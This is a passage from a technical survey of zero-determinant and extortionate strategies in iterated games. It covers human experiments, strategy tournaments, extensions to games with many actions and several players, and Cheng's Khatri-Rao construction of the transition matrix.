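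Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, got the opposite result by changing two conditions. They had 256 students play the same strong extortioner or strong generous program for either 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that the opponent was a computer. Each of the eight combinations had 32 students.

When students knew they were playing a computer, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points over 500 rounds and the generous program 2.26. Cooperation rates were nearly the same, at 68% and 65%, and rose over time against both programs. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. In games of 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When the students did not know what they were facing, the generous program earned more over 60 rounds, and its lead was larger over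 500.

Extra time therefore helped extortion only when people knew they were playing a machine, which they may not expect to be fair and cannot shame. This fits Press and Dyson's remark that refusing makes sense only if the extortioner is paying attention. It also suggests a limit on the 2016 result, since an extortioner outside the laboratory is usually another person. The generous program's line implies that students averaged about 2.75 against it, compared with about 1.65 against the extortioner, so the extortioner's success did not come from offering students a better payoff relation.

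The enforced relation held up in both experiments. The bound on a relation's total error in Ueda's paper of October 2026 holds for any opponent, including people who learn, lose their temper or change their minds. For the strong extortioner, which has scale 1/13 and opens with defection, the expected total of $(s_X - 1) - 3(s_Y - 1)$ over any number of rounds lies between 0 and 13 points. That is at most 0.22 points a round over 60 rounds and 0.026 over 500. The average earnings that Hilbe and colleagues give for 2014 imply an error of about 0.1 points a round, well within the range.

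This bound would also hold if every student had defected throughout and both sides had averaged 1. According to Ueda, these strategies can bring about cooperation through the opponent's learning, because if the line slopes upward, an opponent who learns to earn more raises both payoffs. The experiments show that people do not always learn this, or do not always act on it.

### People against people

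*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) reports an experiment in which pairs of students played 49 rounds against each other. In one version there was no bonus. In a second, one randomly chosen player in each pair could earn an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead of the partner. In a third, either player could earn the bonus this way.

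Without a bonus, players cooperated in 55% of rounds and averaged €0.231. With either kind of bonus, they cooperated in 35% and averaged €0.19. When only one partner could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it. When their partners cooperated more, both players' payoffs rose, but the winners' rose faster, as under extortion. The winners did not give in when their partners defected in protest, and they cooperated no more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Their partners mostly tolerated this.

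Extortion was profitable only because of the €10 bonus. Excluding it, these players earned less than players in generous pairs did in the game with no bonus. The evidence that anyone used a zero-determinant strategy is indirect. Becks and Milinski selected players by their results and checked whether payoffs rose and fell together as they would under such a strategy, but other strategies could produce the same pattern. They concede that they could not formally prove strict extortion in the version where both players could win the bonus.

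Extortion also made partners less willing to play again. When asked whether they would play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), partners of generous players averaged 2.0. In the version with one eligible player, partners of extortioners averaged 5.1, while the extortioners themselves averaged 2.75.

Other studies point to conditions that help extortioners. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortionate strategies readily emerged when one player had more strategic power than the other. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) used an asymmetric game in which one player set a probability of cooperating. Extortioners who cooperated often enough (more than 75% of the time in one version and 50% in another) got more cooperation when the other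 player could see this probability than when only outcomes were visible.

### Opponents who hold out

The students who refused to cooperate were resisting extortion in a crude way. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for strategies that resist it systematically. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner maximizes their own payoff against it by offering a fair split. The extortioner then adapts to the opponent, which reverses the roles in Press and Dyson's scenario.

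A generous zero-determinant strategy has this property. Suppose Y enforces $3 - s_Y = 2(3 - s_X)$, so that Y always falls short of 3 by twice as much as X. If X extorts with factor $\chi$, the two relations together fix both payoffs:

$$s_X = 1 + \frac{2\chi}{2\chi - 1}, \qquad s_Y = 1 + \frac{2}{2\chi - 1}.$$

The table compares this opponent with one who gives in and always cooperates:

| X's factor | X's average if Y always cooperates | Y's average | X's average if Y is generous as above | Y's average |
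|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

X gains by raising the factor against the first opponent but loses by raising it against the second. Both players still enforce their relations exactly. But as long as X does not react, holding out lowers Y's payoff, from 1.91 to 1.40 when the factor is 3, so this kind of strategy protects Y only if X is the one who learns.

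In some games, an extortionate player can also score less than the opponent. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, note that win-stay, lose-shift can outperform a zero-determinant strategy when $T + S < 2P$. In such games both players can average less than $P$, and a player who extorts with factor 2 then falls below $P$ by twice as much as the opponent. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, the strategy (15/16, 9/16, 1/2, 0) extorts with factor 2. Against win-stay, lose-shift, its user averages 2.55 and the opponent 2.77.

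### Tournaments with 195 strategies

A tournament tests a strategy against many fixed opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 45,600 tournaments, each with between 3 and 195 strategies drawn at random from the Axelrod-Python library. There were four types of tournament, with or without random errors and with either a fixed number of rounds or a random ending.

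No strategy did well in all four types of tournament, and no zero-determinant strategy was among the 15 best in any of them. In the standard type, with no errors and a fixed length, ten of the top 15 strategies had been trained by machine learning. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that zero-determinant strategies fall short because they treat every opponent alike and cannot return to mutual cooperation with a strong one.

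Knight and colleagues measured how far the play of each of 204 strategies was from extortion. Strategies closer to extortion tended to finish higher, with a correlation between distance and rank of 0.47 in standard tournaments and 0.59 in those with errors. But playing close to extortion was not enough to do well. The strategy that always defects had an average distance of only 0.06 and finished 203rd. The top strategy had an average distance of 1.06, but it came close to extortion against weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones.

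Adami and Hintze had proposed this selective behaviour, but here it comes from a longer memory instead of a tag. Knight and colleagues also let the strategies evolve in a population where each began with an equal share, leaving out those that knew when a match would end. Only 39 strategies kept more than 1% of the population, and the two that had scored highest in the tournament had the largest shares.

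## 2014 to 2020: more actions and several relations at once

The players in these tournaments and experiments could only cooperate or defect, but many choices, such as how much to give, come in degrees. Between 2014 and 2020, several groups worked out what one player can enforce in games with more than two actions. Extra actions give the player more ways to enforce a relation and, in some games, let the player enforce a second one at the same time.

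### A weight for every action

For example, in a donation game with three actions, players X and Y each give the other 0, 1 or 2 units in every round. For each unit given, the giver loses 1 point and the receiver gains 3. If X gives $x$ units and Y gives $y$, X gets $3y - x$ points and Y gets $3x - y$. Both get 4 if both give 2 units, and both get 0 if neither gives anything.

X now has three Press-Dyson vectors, one for each action, and by Akin's identity each of them averages 0 in the long run. X can therefore multiply them by any weights $c_0, c_1, c_2$ and add them up, and the sum will average 0 too. After a profile $s^r$ in which X gave $x$ units, the entry of this sum is

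$$\sum_j c_j\, p_{X,j}^r - c_x.$$

This is the expected weight of X's next action minus the weight of the action X has just taken. If this difference equals some linear combination $B$ of the payoffs and a constant after every action profile, X forces the average of $B$ to be 0.

Adding the same number to all the weights changes nothing, because the Press-Dyson vectors of one player sum to zero. At most $k_i - 1$ of player $i$'s $k_i$ vectors are therefore linearly independent, so a player can enforce at most $k_i - 1$ independent relations. The limit is one relation in the prisoner's dilemma and two in the donation game.

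Suppose X wants to hold Y's average at $\gamma$, so that $B = 3x - y - \gamma$. With the weights $c_j = -3j$, the terms in $x$ cancel, which leaves a condition on the expected size of X's next gift:

$$\text{expected next gift} = \frac{y + \gamma}{3}.$$

This lies between 0 and 2 for every $y$ if $\gamma$ is between 0 and 4. With $\gamma = 2$, a Y who always gives 2 units gets back 4/3 of a unit on average, which is worth 4 to Y, and so earns $4 - 2 = 2$. A Y who never gives anything gets 2/3 of a unit on average and also earns 2. With the same weights, X can also extort Y, getting three times Y's payoff by returning an average of 0.6 units for each unit Y gave. If Y always gives 2, X averages 4.8 and Y averages 1.6.

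These conditions fix only the expected size of the next gift. If the expected size must be 1, X can give 1 unit or toss a fair coin to decide between giving 0 and 2. The expected weight determines the probabilities when there are two actions, but many strategies satisfy the same equation when there are three or more, which is why McAvoy and Hauert say that the general theory defines zero-determinant strategies only implicitly.

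### One vector or several

Guo (2014), in *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games*, extended Press and Dyson's determinant to two players with any finite numbers of actions. The matrix has a row and a column for each action profile. Adding the columns for the profiles in which player 1 takes action 1 gives a column that contains only player 1's probabilities of taking that action. Guo sets this column equal to the payoff combination, as Press and Dyson did.

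Action 1 has weight 1 and all other actions have weight 0, which is more restrictive than necessary. In the donation game, X can pin Y only at values from 3 to 4 with the vector for giving 2 units, only at values from 0 to 1 with the vector for giving nothing, and at no value with the vector for giving 1 unit. But if the middle action has any weight strictly between those of the other two, X can pin Y at every value from 0 to 4, as long as the scale is small enough.

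Guo's formula for extortion has a similar gap. In a symmetric game with $n$ actions, let $a_{ii}$ be the payoff when both players take action $i$, with action 1 as full cooperation and action $n$ as full defection. After both players have taken a middle action $i$, the formula gives player 1 the following probability of taking action 1 next:

$$\theta\,(1 - \lambda)(a_{ii} - a_{nn}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the extortion factor and $\theta$ the scale. For $\lambda > 1$ this is negative whenever the middle action pays the pair more than full defection does. In the donation game, two players who each give 1 unit get 2 points instead of 0, so the formula fails for every factor above 1, although X can extort with several vectors.

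Guo's example games have only two actions, so this problem does not come up. One is the snowdrift game, in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector gets $1 + r$ against a cooperator, who gets $1 - r$. If $r$ is less than 1, the extortion factor can be at most $(1+r)/(1-r)$, which is 3 when $r = 0.5$. This limit is the ratio of the defector's payoff to the cooperator's when only one player cooperates, and it applies for the same reason as in the public goods game.

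### Two actions against a continuum

McAvoy and Hauert replaced the list of weights with a function $\psi$ that assigns a number to every possible action, even when there are infinitely many. They use "autocratic strategies" for all strategies that enforce a linear relation between payoffs, because the vanishing determinant is no longer the important feature when there are more than two actions.

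In their main example, players can give any amount $s$ from 0 to some maximum $K$, which costs the giver $c(s)$ and benefits the other player by $b(s)$. X can hold Y's average payoff at $\gamma$ by choosing each gift so that its expected benefit is $c(y) + \gamma$, which offsets the cost of Y's last gift $y$ and adds $\gamma$. This works for every $\gamma$ from 0 to $b(K) - c(K)$.

X can do this with only two actions, by giving $K$ with probability $(c(y) + \gamma)/b(K)$ and nothing otherwise, though X still has to respond to every amount that Y might give. X can also do it without randomizing, by making the gift whose benefit is $c(y) + \gamma$.

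The two methods enforce the same relation but can leave X with very different payoffs. In one of McAvoy and Hauert's settings, a gift of size $s$ has cost $c(s) = 2s$ to the giver and benefit $b(s) = 5(1 - e^{-2s})$ to the recipient, and the largest possible gift is $K = 2$. Large gifts therefore add little benefit for their cost. Suppose Y always gives 0.805, which lowers Y's payoff by 1.61 and raises X's by 4, and X wants to hold Y's average payoff at 0.5. X's gifts must then bring Y an average benefit of 2.11.

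| X's method | X's gifts | X's average cost | X's average payoff | Y's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 2 units in 43% of rounds, otherwise nothing | 1.72 | 2.28 | 0.5 |
| One exact gift | 0.274 units in every round | 0.55 | 3.45 | 0.5 |

The same setting changes the value of generosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, two generous players reach the payoff of full cooperation, which is the best they can both get. Here, two players who both give the maximum get only 0.91 each, while two who both give 0.805 get 2.39 each. The highest baseline X can enforce in a generous relation is 0.91, so X cannot use 2.39. McAvoy and Hauert conclude that mutual generosity need not be an equilibrium when players can cooperate to different degrees.

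They also give a quick test for whether two actions are enough. Let $B(x, y)$ be the combination that X wants to average 0. Without discounting, X can enforce the relation using only the actions $s_1$ and $s_2$ if and only if, possibly after switching the sign of $B$,

$$B(s_1, y) \le 0 \le B(s_2, y) \quad \text{for every action } y \text{ of the opponent.}$$

This is the sign test for groups with two actions each, with $s_1$ as cooperation. A small enough scale again makes X's probabilities valid. If a pair of actions fails the test, X cannot use that pair to enforce the relation with discounted payoffs either.

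The test also shows that a player can fix their own payoff at a value $C$ using two actions exactly when one action never pays more than $C$ and the other never pays less. Al Daoud, Kesidis and Liebeherr (2014), in *An Iterated Game of Uncoordinated Sharing of Licensed Spectrum Using Zero-Determinant Strategies*, proved this for all two-action games, where such a $C$ exists exactly when the highest payoff from one action is no higher than the lowest payoff from the other.

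The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition, since cooperating gives 3 or 0 and defecting gives 5 or 1. The condition holds in the case Al Daoud and colleagues considered, where wireless providers share a radio channel without coordinating. A provider's data rate is 0 when it stays silent and positive when it transmits, even if a rival interferes. The provider can therefore hold its own average rate at any value from 0 up to the rate it gets under interference, by staying silent in some rounds.

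### Why enforced relations never clash

Ueda and Tanaka proved that when several players enforce relations in the same finite game, those relations cannot contradict each other. For example, if player 1 can hold player 3's average payoff at 2, player 2 cannot hold it at 3.

Zero-determinant strategies can be described geometrically. A player's Press-Dyson vectors span one linear space, and the payoff vectors and the constant vector $\mathbf{1}$ span another. A strategy is zero-determinant if the two spaces share a nonzero vector. The dimension of their intersection is the number of independent relations that the player enforces, provided the payoff vectors and $\mathbf{1}$ are linearly independent.

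The relations that players enforce with zero-determinant strategies are always compatible, meaning that their equations have a common solution. If any number of players use zero-determinant strategies and the others use any memory-one strategies, the resulting Markov chain has at least one stationary distribution $u$. Every Press-Dyson vector of every player averages 0 under $u$, and so does every linear combination of these vectors. The payoffs $V_i \cdot u$ therefore satisfy all the enforced equations at once.

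Ueda and Tanaka's own proof is by contradiction. If the relations $Ec_3 - 2 = 0$ and $Ec_3 - 3 = 0$ were both enforced, then $V_3 - 2 \cdot \mathbf{1}$ and $V_3 - 3 \cdot \mathbf{1}$ would be combinations of Press-Dyson vectors, and so would their difference, $\mathbf{1}$. This is impossible because every combination of Press-Dyson vectors averages 0, while $\mathbf{1}$ averages 1.

If player 1 has a valid strategy that holds player 3's payoff at 2, then any strategy player 2 designs to hold that payoff at 3 must include a probability below 0 or above 1, so it is invalid.

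The compatibility result also means that no player can sabotage an alliance of zero-determinant players by joining it and enforcing a contradictory relation. He, Dai, Ning and Dutta had already extended the theory to any number of players and actions in 2016. According to Ueda and Tanaka, the 2016 paper showed that each player can have at most one "master", meaning a player who fixes their payoff.

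Compatibility alone prevents two players only from fixing a third player's average payoff at different values. Suppose player 3 gets 1 point if players 1 and 2 both help, −1 if both harm, and 0 if they do different things. Player 1 can hold player 3's average at 0 by switching actions with probability 1/2 after players 1 and 2 take the same action, and repeating its last action otherwise. Player 2 can use the same rule at the same time, so that both players fix player 3's average at 0.

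### When relations are independent

In that example, player 2's relation adds nothing to player 1's, just as a second tit-for-tat player's relation adds nothing to the first's. Ueda and Tanaka proved that this redundancy cannot occur when every player enforcing a relation gives each action a positive probability after every action profile.

To see why with two players, suppose that a weighted sum of player 1's Press-Dyson vectors and a weighted sum of player 2's add up to zero. Consider a profile in which each player takes their own lowest-weighted action. The expected weight of a player's next action cannot be below their lowest weight, so neither player's entry for this profile can be negative. The two entries add up to 0, so both are 0. But a player who takes every action with positive probability can have an entry of 0 only if all their weights are equal, which makes their weighted sum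 the zero vector. Two such players therefore cannot enforce the same relation, and the argument extends to any number of players.

So a strategy that enforces equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma must rule out some action after some profile. Otherwise both players could use it and would enforce the same relation. All the fair strategies so far rule out an action in this way, including (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

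Independent relations can determine every payoff. In the public goods game with three players and a multiplication factor of 1.6, each player can pin the mean payoff of the other two. Suppose player 1 chooses 0.3, player 2 chooses 0.2 and player 3 chooses 0.4. The three relations are

$$Ec_2 + Ec_3 = 0.6, \qquad Ec_1 + Ec_3 = 0.4, \qquad Ec_1 + Ec_2 = 0.8,$$

and their only solution is 0.3 for player 1, 0.5 for player 2 and 0.1 for player 3. There are strategies for all three that give both actions positive probability after every profile. In a game with $n$ players, there can be at most $n$ independent relations in total, because $n$ of them already fix all the payoffs.

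### One player who fixes both payoffs

With three actions, a single player may be able to enforce two relations, which in a two-player game fixes both payoffs. Ueda and Tanaka's example is a symmetric game in which almost every profile pays 0 to both players. The exceptions are the profiles (1,2) and (2,1), in which one player takes action 1 and the other takes action 2. With one of their choices of numbers, the player who took action 1 then gets 2 points and the other gets 1. Player 1 uses this strategy:

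| Last profile | Payoffs of players 1 and 2 | Probability of action 1 next | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 2 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2,1) | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Any other | 0 and 0 | Player 1 repeats the last action | | |

The Press-Dyson vectors have nonzero entries only at the two profiles that pay something. Let $v_{12}$ and $v_{21}$ be the long-run frequencies of these profiles. Akin's identity for actions 1 and 2 gives

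$$-0.2\,v_{12} + 0.25\,v_{21} = 0, \qquad 0.1\,v_{12} - 0.3\,v_{21} = 0.$$

The only solution is $v_{12} = v_{21} = 0$, so both players average 0 whatever player 2 does. The solution is unique because neither equation is a multiple of the other. In general, suppose that after (1,2) player 1 leaves action 1 with probability $p$ and moves to action 2 with probability $q$, and that after (2,1) player 1 leaves action 2 with probability $q'$ and moves to action 1 with probability $p'$. The strategy works only if $pq' \neq p'q$.

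Player 1 enforces this result by eventually taking action 3 and repeating it for ever, which gives both players 0 from then on. Every round with a nonzero payoff carries a 5% or 10% risk that player 1 switches to action 3. Player 1's payoff vector is 20 times the Press-Dyson vector for action 3, so player 1's expected total is at most 20 points. If player 1 starts with action 1 and player 2 always takes action 2, player 1 is equally likely to end up repeating action 2 or action 3 for ever. The expected totals are then 10 points for player 1 and 5 for player 2.

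Player 1 does not need to see what player 2 did. In a variant, the players observe only a public signal, which appears with probability 0.9 when the payoffs are not 0 and never appears otherwise. Player 1 makes up for the missed signals by reacting more strongly to the ones that appear. For instance, after taking action 1 and seeing the signal, player 1 moves to action 3 with probability 1/9 instead of 1/10. This keeps both averages at 0.

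In a symmetric game, a player who fixes both payoffs has to fix them at the same value, so this kind of control can't secure that player more than the opponent gets. Suppose player 1 could fix their own payoff at 3 and player 2's at 1. By symmetry, player 2 could fix their own payoff at 3 and player 1's at 1. If both did so at once, player 1's average payoff would have to be both 3 and 1, which the compatibility result rules out.

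Ueda and Tanaka also showed that a player cannot fix both players' payoffs at a common value $C$ in a symmetric game if all of a player's payoffs are different. Write $V_1(x, y)$ for player 1's payoff when player 1 takes $x$ and player 2 takes $y$. To fix their own payoff, player 1 needs an action $a$ that always gives them at least $C$ and an action $b$ that always gives them at most $C$. To fix player 2's payoff, player 1 needs an action $a'$ that always gives player 2 at least $C$ and an action $b'$ that always gives player 2 at most $C$. By symmetry, player 1 gets at least $C$ whenever player 2 takes $a'$, and at most $C$ whenever player 2 takes $b'$. So $V_1(a, b')$ and $V_1(b, a')$ both equal $C$, which contradicts the assumption that player 1's payoffs are all different.

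In games without this symmetry, the two values can differ. If player 1's action alone determines both players' payoffs, player 1 can choose each action with the right frequency to fix any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the actions produces.

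## 2021: one transition matrix for any finite game

The 2012 transition matrix describes two players with two actions each, and each later extension had its own bookkeeping. In 2021 Cheng gave a single method of building the matrix for any finite game, with any number of players, who may have different numbers of actions. Ueda and Tanaka had already written the transition probabilities as products with one factor per player. Cheng's method gives each product a definite place in the matrix, which makes it easy to find the sums of rows that depend on one player alone.

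### One table per player

Player $i$'s strategy can be written as a matrix $L_i$ with one row for each action and one column for each profile. The entry $p_{i,j}^r$ in row $j$ and column $r$ is the probability that player $i$ plays action $j$ after profile $s^r$, so each column sums to 1. The product $L_i x(t)$ gives the probabilities of player $i$'s actions in round $t+1$.

The joint matrix $L$ needs the probabilities of whole profiles. If the players choose independently given the last profile $s^r$, they take the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ next with probability

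$$p_{1,a_1}^r \times p_{2,a_2}^r \times \dots \times p_{n,a_n}^r.$$

This product is the entry of $L$ in column $r$ and in the row of the profile $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$.

The Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, produces all these entries in the right order. It multiplies each entry of one list by the whole of the next list, so $(a, b) \otimes (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd)$. The last list changes fastest, just as the last player's action does in the alphabetical list of profiles. Therefore

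$$\mathrm{Col}_r(L) = \mathrm{Col}_r(L_1) \otimes \mathrm{Col}_r(L_2) \otimes \dots \otimes \mathrm{Col}_r(L_n).$$

This column-by-column Kronecker product is called the Khatri-Rao product and is written $L = L_1 * L_2 * \dots * L_n$. Cheng calls the resulting rule $x(t+1) = L\,x(t)$ the profile evolutionary equation.

Cheng derives it with the semi-tensor product, a form of matrix multiplication that also works when the sizes of the two matrices do not match. For two column vectors it is the Kronecker product, and for matrices of matching sizes it is ordinary multiplication. This lets Cheng treat actions and profiles as vectors. In a game with 2, 3 and 2 actions, the profile (2,1,2) becomes

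$$(0,1) \otimes (1,0,0) \otimes (0,1),$$

a vector of length 12 whose only 1 is in position 8, and (2,1,2) is indeed the eighth profile in the list.

### One column of a 2 × 3 × 2 game

Cheng works through a game of this size, in which player 2 has chosen probabilities that control the other players' payoffs. After the profile (1,1,1), player 1 takes actions 1 and 2 with probabilities (0.2, 0.8). Player 2's three probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and player 3's two are (0.15, 0.85). The first column of $L$ therefore begins with $0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.009$ and $0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.051$. The whole column, with row numbers in brackets, is:

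| Next actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 takes action 1 | Player 3 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.009 (row 1) | 0.051 (row 2) |
| 1 and 2 | 0.018 (row 3) | 0.102 (row 4) |
| 1 and 3 | 0.003 (row 5) | 0.017 (row 6) |
| 2 and 1 | 0.036 (row 7) | 0.204 (row 8) |
| 2 and 2 | 0.072 (row 9) | 0.408 (row 10) |
| 2 and 3 | 0.012 (row 11) | 0.068 (row 12) |

Player 2 takes action 1 in rows 1, 2, 7 and 8. These entries add up to $0.009 + 0.051 + 0.036 + 0.204 = 0.3$, which is the probability in player 2's own table. Likewise, rows 3, 4, 9 and 10 add up to 0.6, and the odd-numbered rows add up to player 3's 0.15.

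### Adding rows isolates one player

This works in every column of every such matrix. For each player $i$ and action $j$, the rows of $L$ in which player $i$ takes action $j$ add up to $p_{i,j}$, or in symbols

$$\xi_{i,j}^{\mathsf T} L = p_{i,j}.$$

The proof takes one line. In column $r$, every entry in the sum contains the factor $p_{i,j}^r$, while the other players' actions run through all combinations. The sum therefore splits into

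$$p_{i,j}^r \times \prod_{m \neq i} \bigl(p_{m,1}^r + p_{m,2}^r + \dots + p_{m,k_m}^r\bigr) = p_{i,j}^r,$$

because every bracket equals 1.

The rows to add for action $j$ of player $i$ form blocks of $b$ consecutive rows, where $b$ is the product of the numbers of actions of all players listed after player $i$, or 1 for the last player. A new block starts every $b\,k_i$ rows. For player 2 in the example, $b = 2$ and $b\,k_2 = 6$, so the rows for action 1 are 1–2 and 7–8. The rows for each of player 1's actions form a single block of six, and those for each of player 3's actions are every second row.

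If we subtract the identity matrix $I$ from $L$ first, the same sum of rows gives the Press-Dyson vector:

$$\xi_{i,j}^{\mathsf T} (L - I) = p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}.$$

Because a stationary distribution $u$ satisfies $(L - I)u = 0$, multiplying the last equation by $u$ gives $(p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}) \cdot u = 0$, which is Akin's identity. Cheng and Li use this shortcut in their 2023 paper, whereas Cheng had earlier used determinants.

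The example confirms it. The table gives player 2's probability of taking action 1 after each profile, and the stationary distribution that results from the strategies Cheng assigns to players 1 and 3:

| Last profile | Probability that player 2 takes action 1 next | Long-run frequency of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0.3 | 0.0731 |
| (1,1,2) | 0.55 | 0.075 |
| (1,2,1) | 0.2 | 0.0715 |
| (1,2,2) | 0.5 | 0.082 |
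| (1,3,1) | 0.4 | 0.126 |
| (1,3,2) | 0.3 | 0.0775 |
| (2,1,1) | 0.2 | 0.0434 |
| (2,1,2) | 0.15 | 0.1002 |
| (2,2,1) | 0.1 | 0.0475 |
| (2,2,2) | 0.25 | 0.1278 |
| (2,3,1) | 0.1 | 0.0683 |
| (2,3,2) | 0.3 | 0.1077 |

The frequencies of the four profiles in which player 2 takes action 1 add up to 0.2917. The average of the probabilities, weighted by the frequencies, is also 0.2917.

### What independence means here

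Multiplying the players' probabilities assumes that their next actions are independent given the last profile. Cheng did this without stating the assumption, which Cheng and Li make explicit. The players' actions can still be correlated over the course of the game.

Suppose two players use strict tit-for-tat and start at CC or DD with probability 1/2 each. In the next round they are again at CC or DD with probability 1/2 each. The matrix $L$ gives this result because it multiplies the players' probabilities within each column and then averages over the columns. Averaging first would give each player probability 1/2 of cooperating, and multiplying those averages would wrongly give all four profiles probability 1/4.

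The assumption fails if the players react to a shared random signal. In an example by Ueda and Tanaka, the players never see each other's actions. They learn only who won the round, and after mutual cooperation each is equally likely to win. Player 1 then cooperates again with probability 0.99 after winning and 0.95 after losing, which averages 0.97. Suppose player 2 cooperates after losing and defects after winning. The column of $L$ for mutual cooperation is then different from what the product rule gives:

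| Next profile | Actual probability | Product of the players' average probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| CD | 0.475 | 0.485 |
| DC | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| DD | 0.025 | 0.015 |

The product rule gets all four entries wrong, but the rows in which player 1 cooperates add up to 0.97 in both columns. The sums agree because the probabilities of all the profiles in which player 1 cooperates always add up to the probability that player 1 cooperates. The row-sum lemma and Akin's identity therefore hold without independence.

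In an example from Ueda and Tanaka, player 1 holds player 2's average payoff at 2.75 by responding to a win-or-loss signal, without seeing player 2's actions. The game has payoffs T = 4.5, R = 4, P = 1.5 and S = 1. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector wins with probability 0.8. After defecting, player 1 cooperates with probability 0.05 following a win and 0.01 following a loss. Averaged over the signal, player 1's cooperation probabilities after CC, CD, DC and DD are 0.97, 0.958, 0.042 and 0.03. The Press-Dyson vector is then exactly $-0.024\,(V_2 - 2.75 \cdot \mathbf{1})$.

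### The two-player matrix

For two players with two actions each, the recipe gives back the matrix of the prisoner's dilemma. Column $r$ of $L$ is

$$(p^r,\ 1-p^r) \otimes (q^r,\ 1-q^r) = \bigl(p^rq^r,\ p^r(1-q^r),\ (1-p^r)q^r,\ (1-p^r)(1-q^r)\bigr),$$

so each column contains only its own $p^r$ and $q^r$.

Cheng's paper and both versions of Cheng and Li's give a different matrix. The top row of their final matrix is $p^1q^1,\ p^1q^2,\ p^2q^1,\ p^2q^2$, so only four of the eight probabilities appear. That matrix is correct only for two players who each react to their own last action and ignore the other's. For the unreliable tit-for-tat player and the forgiving opponent, it would give average payoffs of 3.65 and 1.65 instead of 2.775 and 2.525. The error doesn't affect the rest of the papers, because their numerical 12 × 12 matrix follows the correct rule.

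### Primitive matrices

To carry over the 2012 argument, Cheng assumes that $L$ is primitive, which means that some power of $L$ has only positive entries. In the game, this means that after some fixed number of rounds every profile is possible, whatever the starting profile was.

If every player's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, every entry of $L$ is positive, but a matrix with some zeros can also be primitive. For example, the extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) never cooperates after mutual defection. Against an opponent who tosses a coin in every round, neither CC nor CD can occur in the round after DD, so $L$ has two zeros. Both can occur two rounds after DD, by way of DC, and $L^2$ has no zeros.

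By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, every primitive $L$, like every positive one, has exactly one stationary distribution $u$. All entries of $u$ are positive, and the chain converges to $u$ whatever happens in the first round.

Cheng points out that the matrices that are not primitive form a set of measure zero. A pair of strategies drawn at random will almost never produce one. But people do not choose strategies at random, and many of the best-known ones use probabilities of 0 and 1. Three pairs show what can happen:

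| Pair of strategies | What play does | Stationary distributions | Rank of $L - I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | Stays at CC, stays at DD, or alternates between CD and DC | Infinitely many | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift against a player who switches action every round | Cycles through CC, CD, DC and DD for ever | One, with 1/4 on each profile | 3 |
| A player who cooperates only after CC, and then not always, against one who never cooperates after DD but is otherwise random | Ends at DD | One, with all its weight on DD | 3 |

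The last pair is Cheng's own example of a non-primitive matrix. The last two cases still have only one stationary distribution, so primitivity is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness.

### The determinant with κ rows

The determinant argument depends on the rank in the table's last column. Let $M = L - I$. As in the two-player case, the rows of $M$ add up to the zero row, so its determinant is 0 and its rank is at most $\kappa - 1$. If $L$ is primitive, the solutions of $Mx = 0$ are the multiples of $u$, so the rank is exactly $\kappa - 1$.

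As in the two-player case, every column of the adjugate $M^*$ solves $Mx = 0$ and is therefore a multiple of $u$. The argument needs this multiple to be nonzero, which Cheng proves as follows. The entries of column $s$ of $M^*$ are, up to sign, the determinants of the matrices obtained by deleting row $s$ and one column from $M$. If they were all 0, the remaining $\kappa - 1$ rows of $M$ would be linearly dependent. Row $s$ is minus the sum of those rows, so $M$ would have rank below $\kappa - 1$, contradicting the fact that its rank is $\kappa - 1$. Hence $\mathrm{Col}_s(M^*) = c_s u$ with $c_s \neq 0$ for every $s$.

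Now choose a player $i$, an action $j$ and any row $s$ in which player $i$ takes action $j$. Add all the other rows with this property to row $s$. The determinant remains 0, and by the row-sum lemma row $s$ becomes $p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}$. Expanding the determinant along this row gives

$$0 = (p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}) \cdot \mathrm{Col}_s(M^*) = c_s\,(p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}) \cdot u.$$

Since $c_s$ is not 0, this is Akin's identity again, and the payoff relation follows from it as before. The columns in Press and Dyson's determinant correspond to rows here because their matrix is the transpose of $L$.

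The determinants also give an explicit formula for the payoffs, which the identity alone does not. Let $M_s(f)$ be the matrix $M$ with row $s$ replaced by the vector $f$. Expanding along that row gives $\det M_s(f) = c_s\, f \cdot u$, so for every player $i$

$$Ec_i = \frac{\det M_s(V_i)}{\det M_s(\mathbf{1})}.$$

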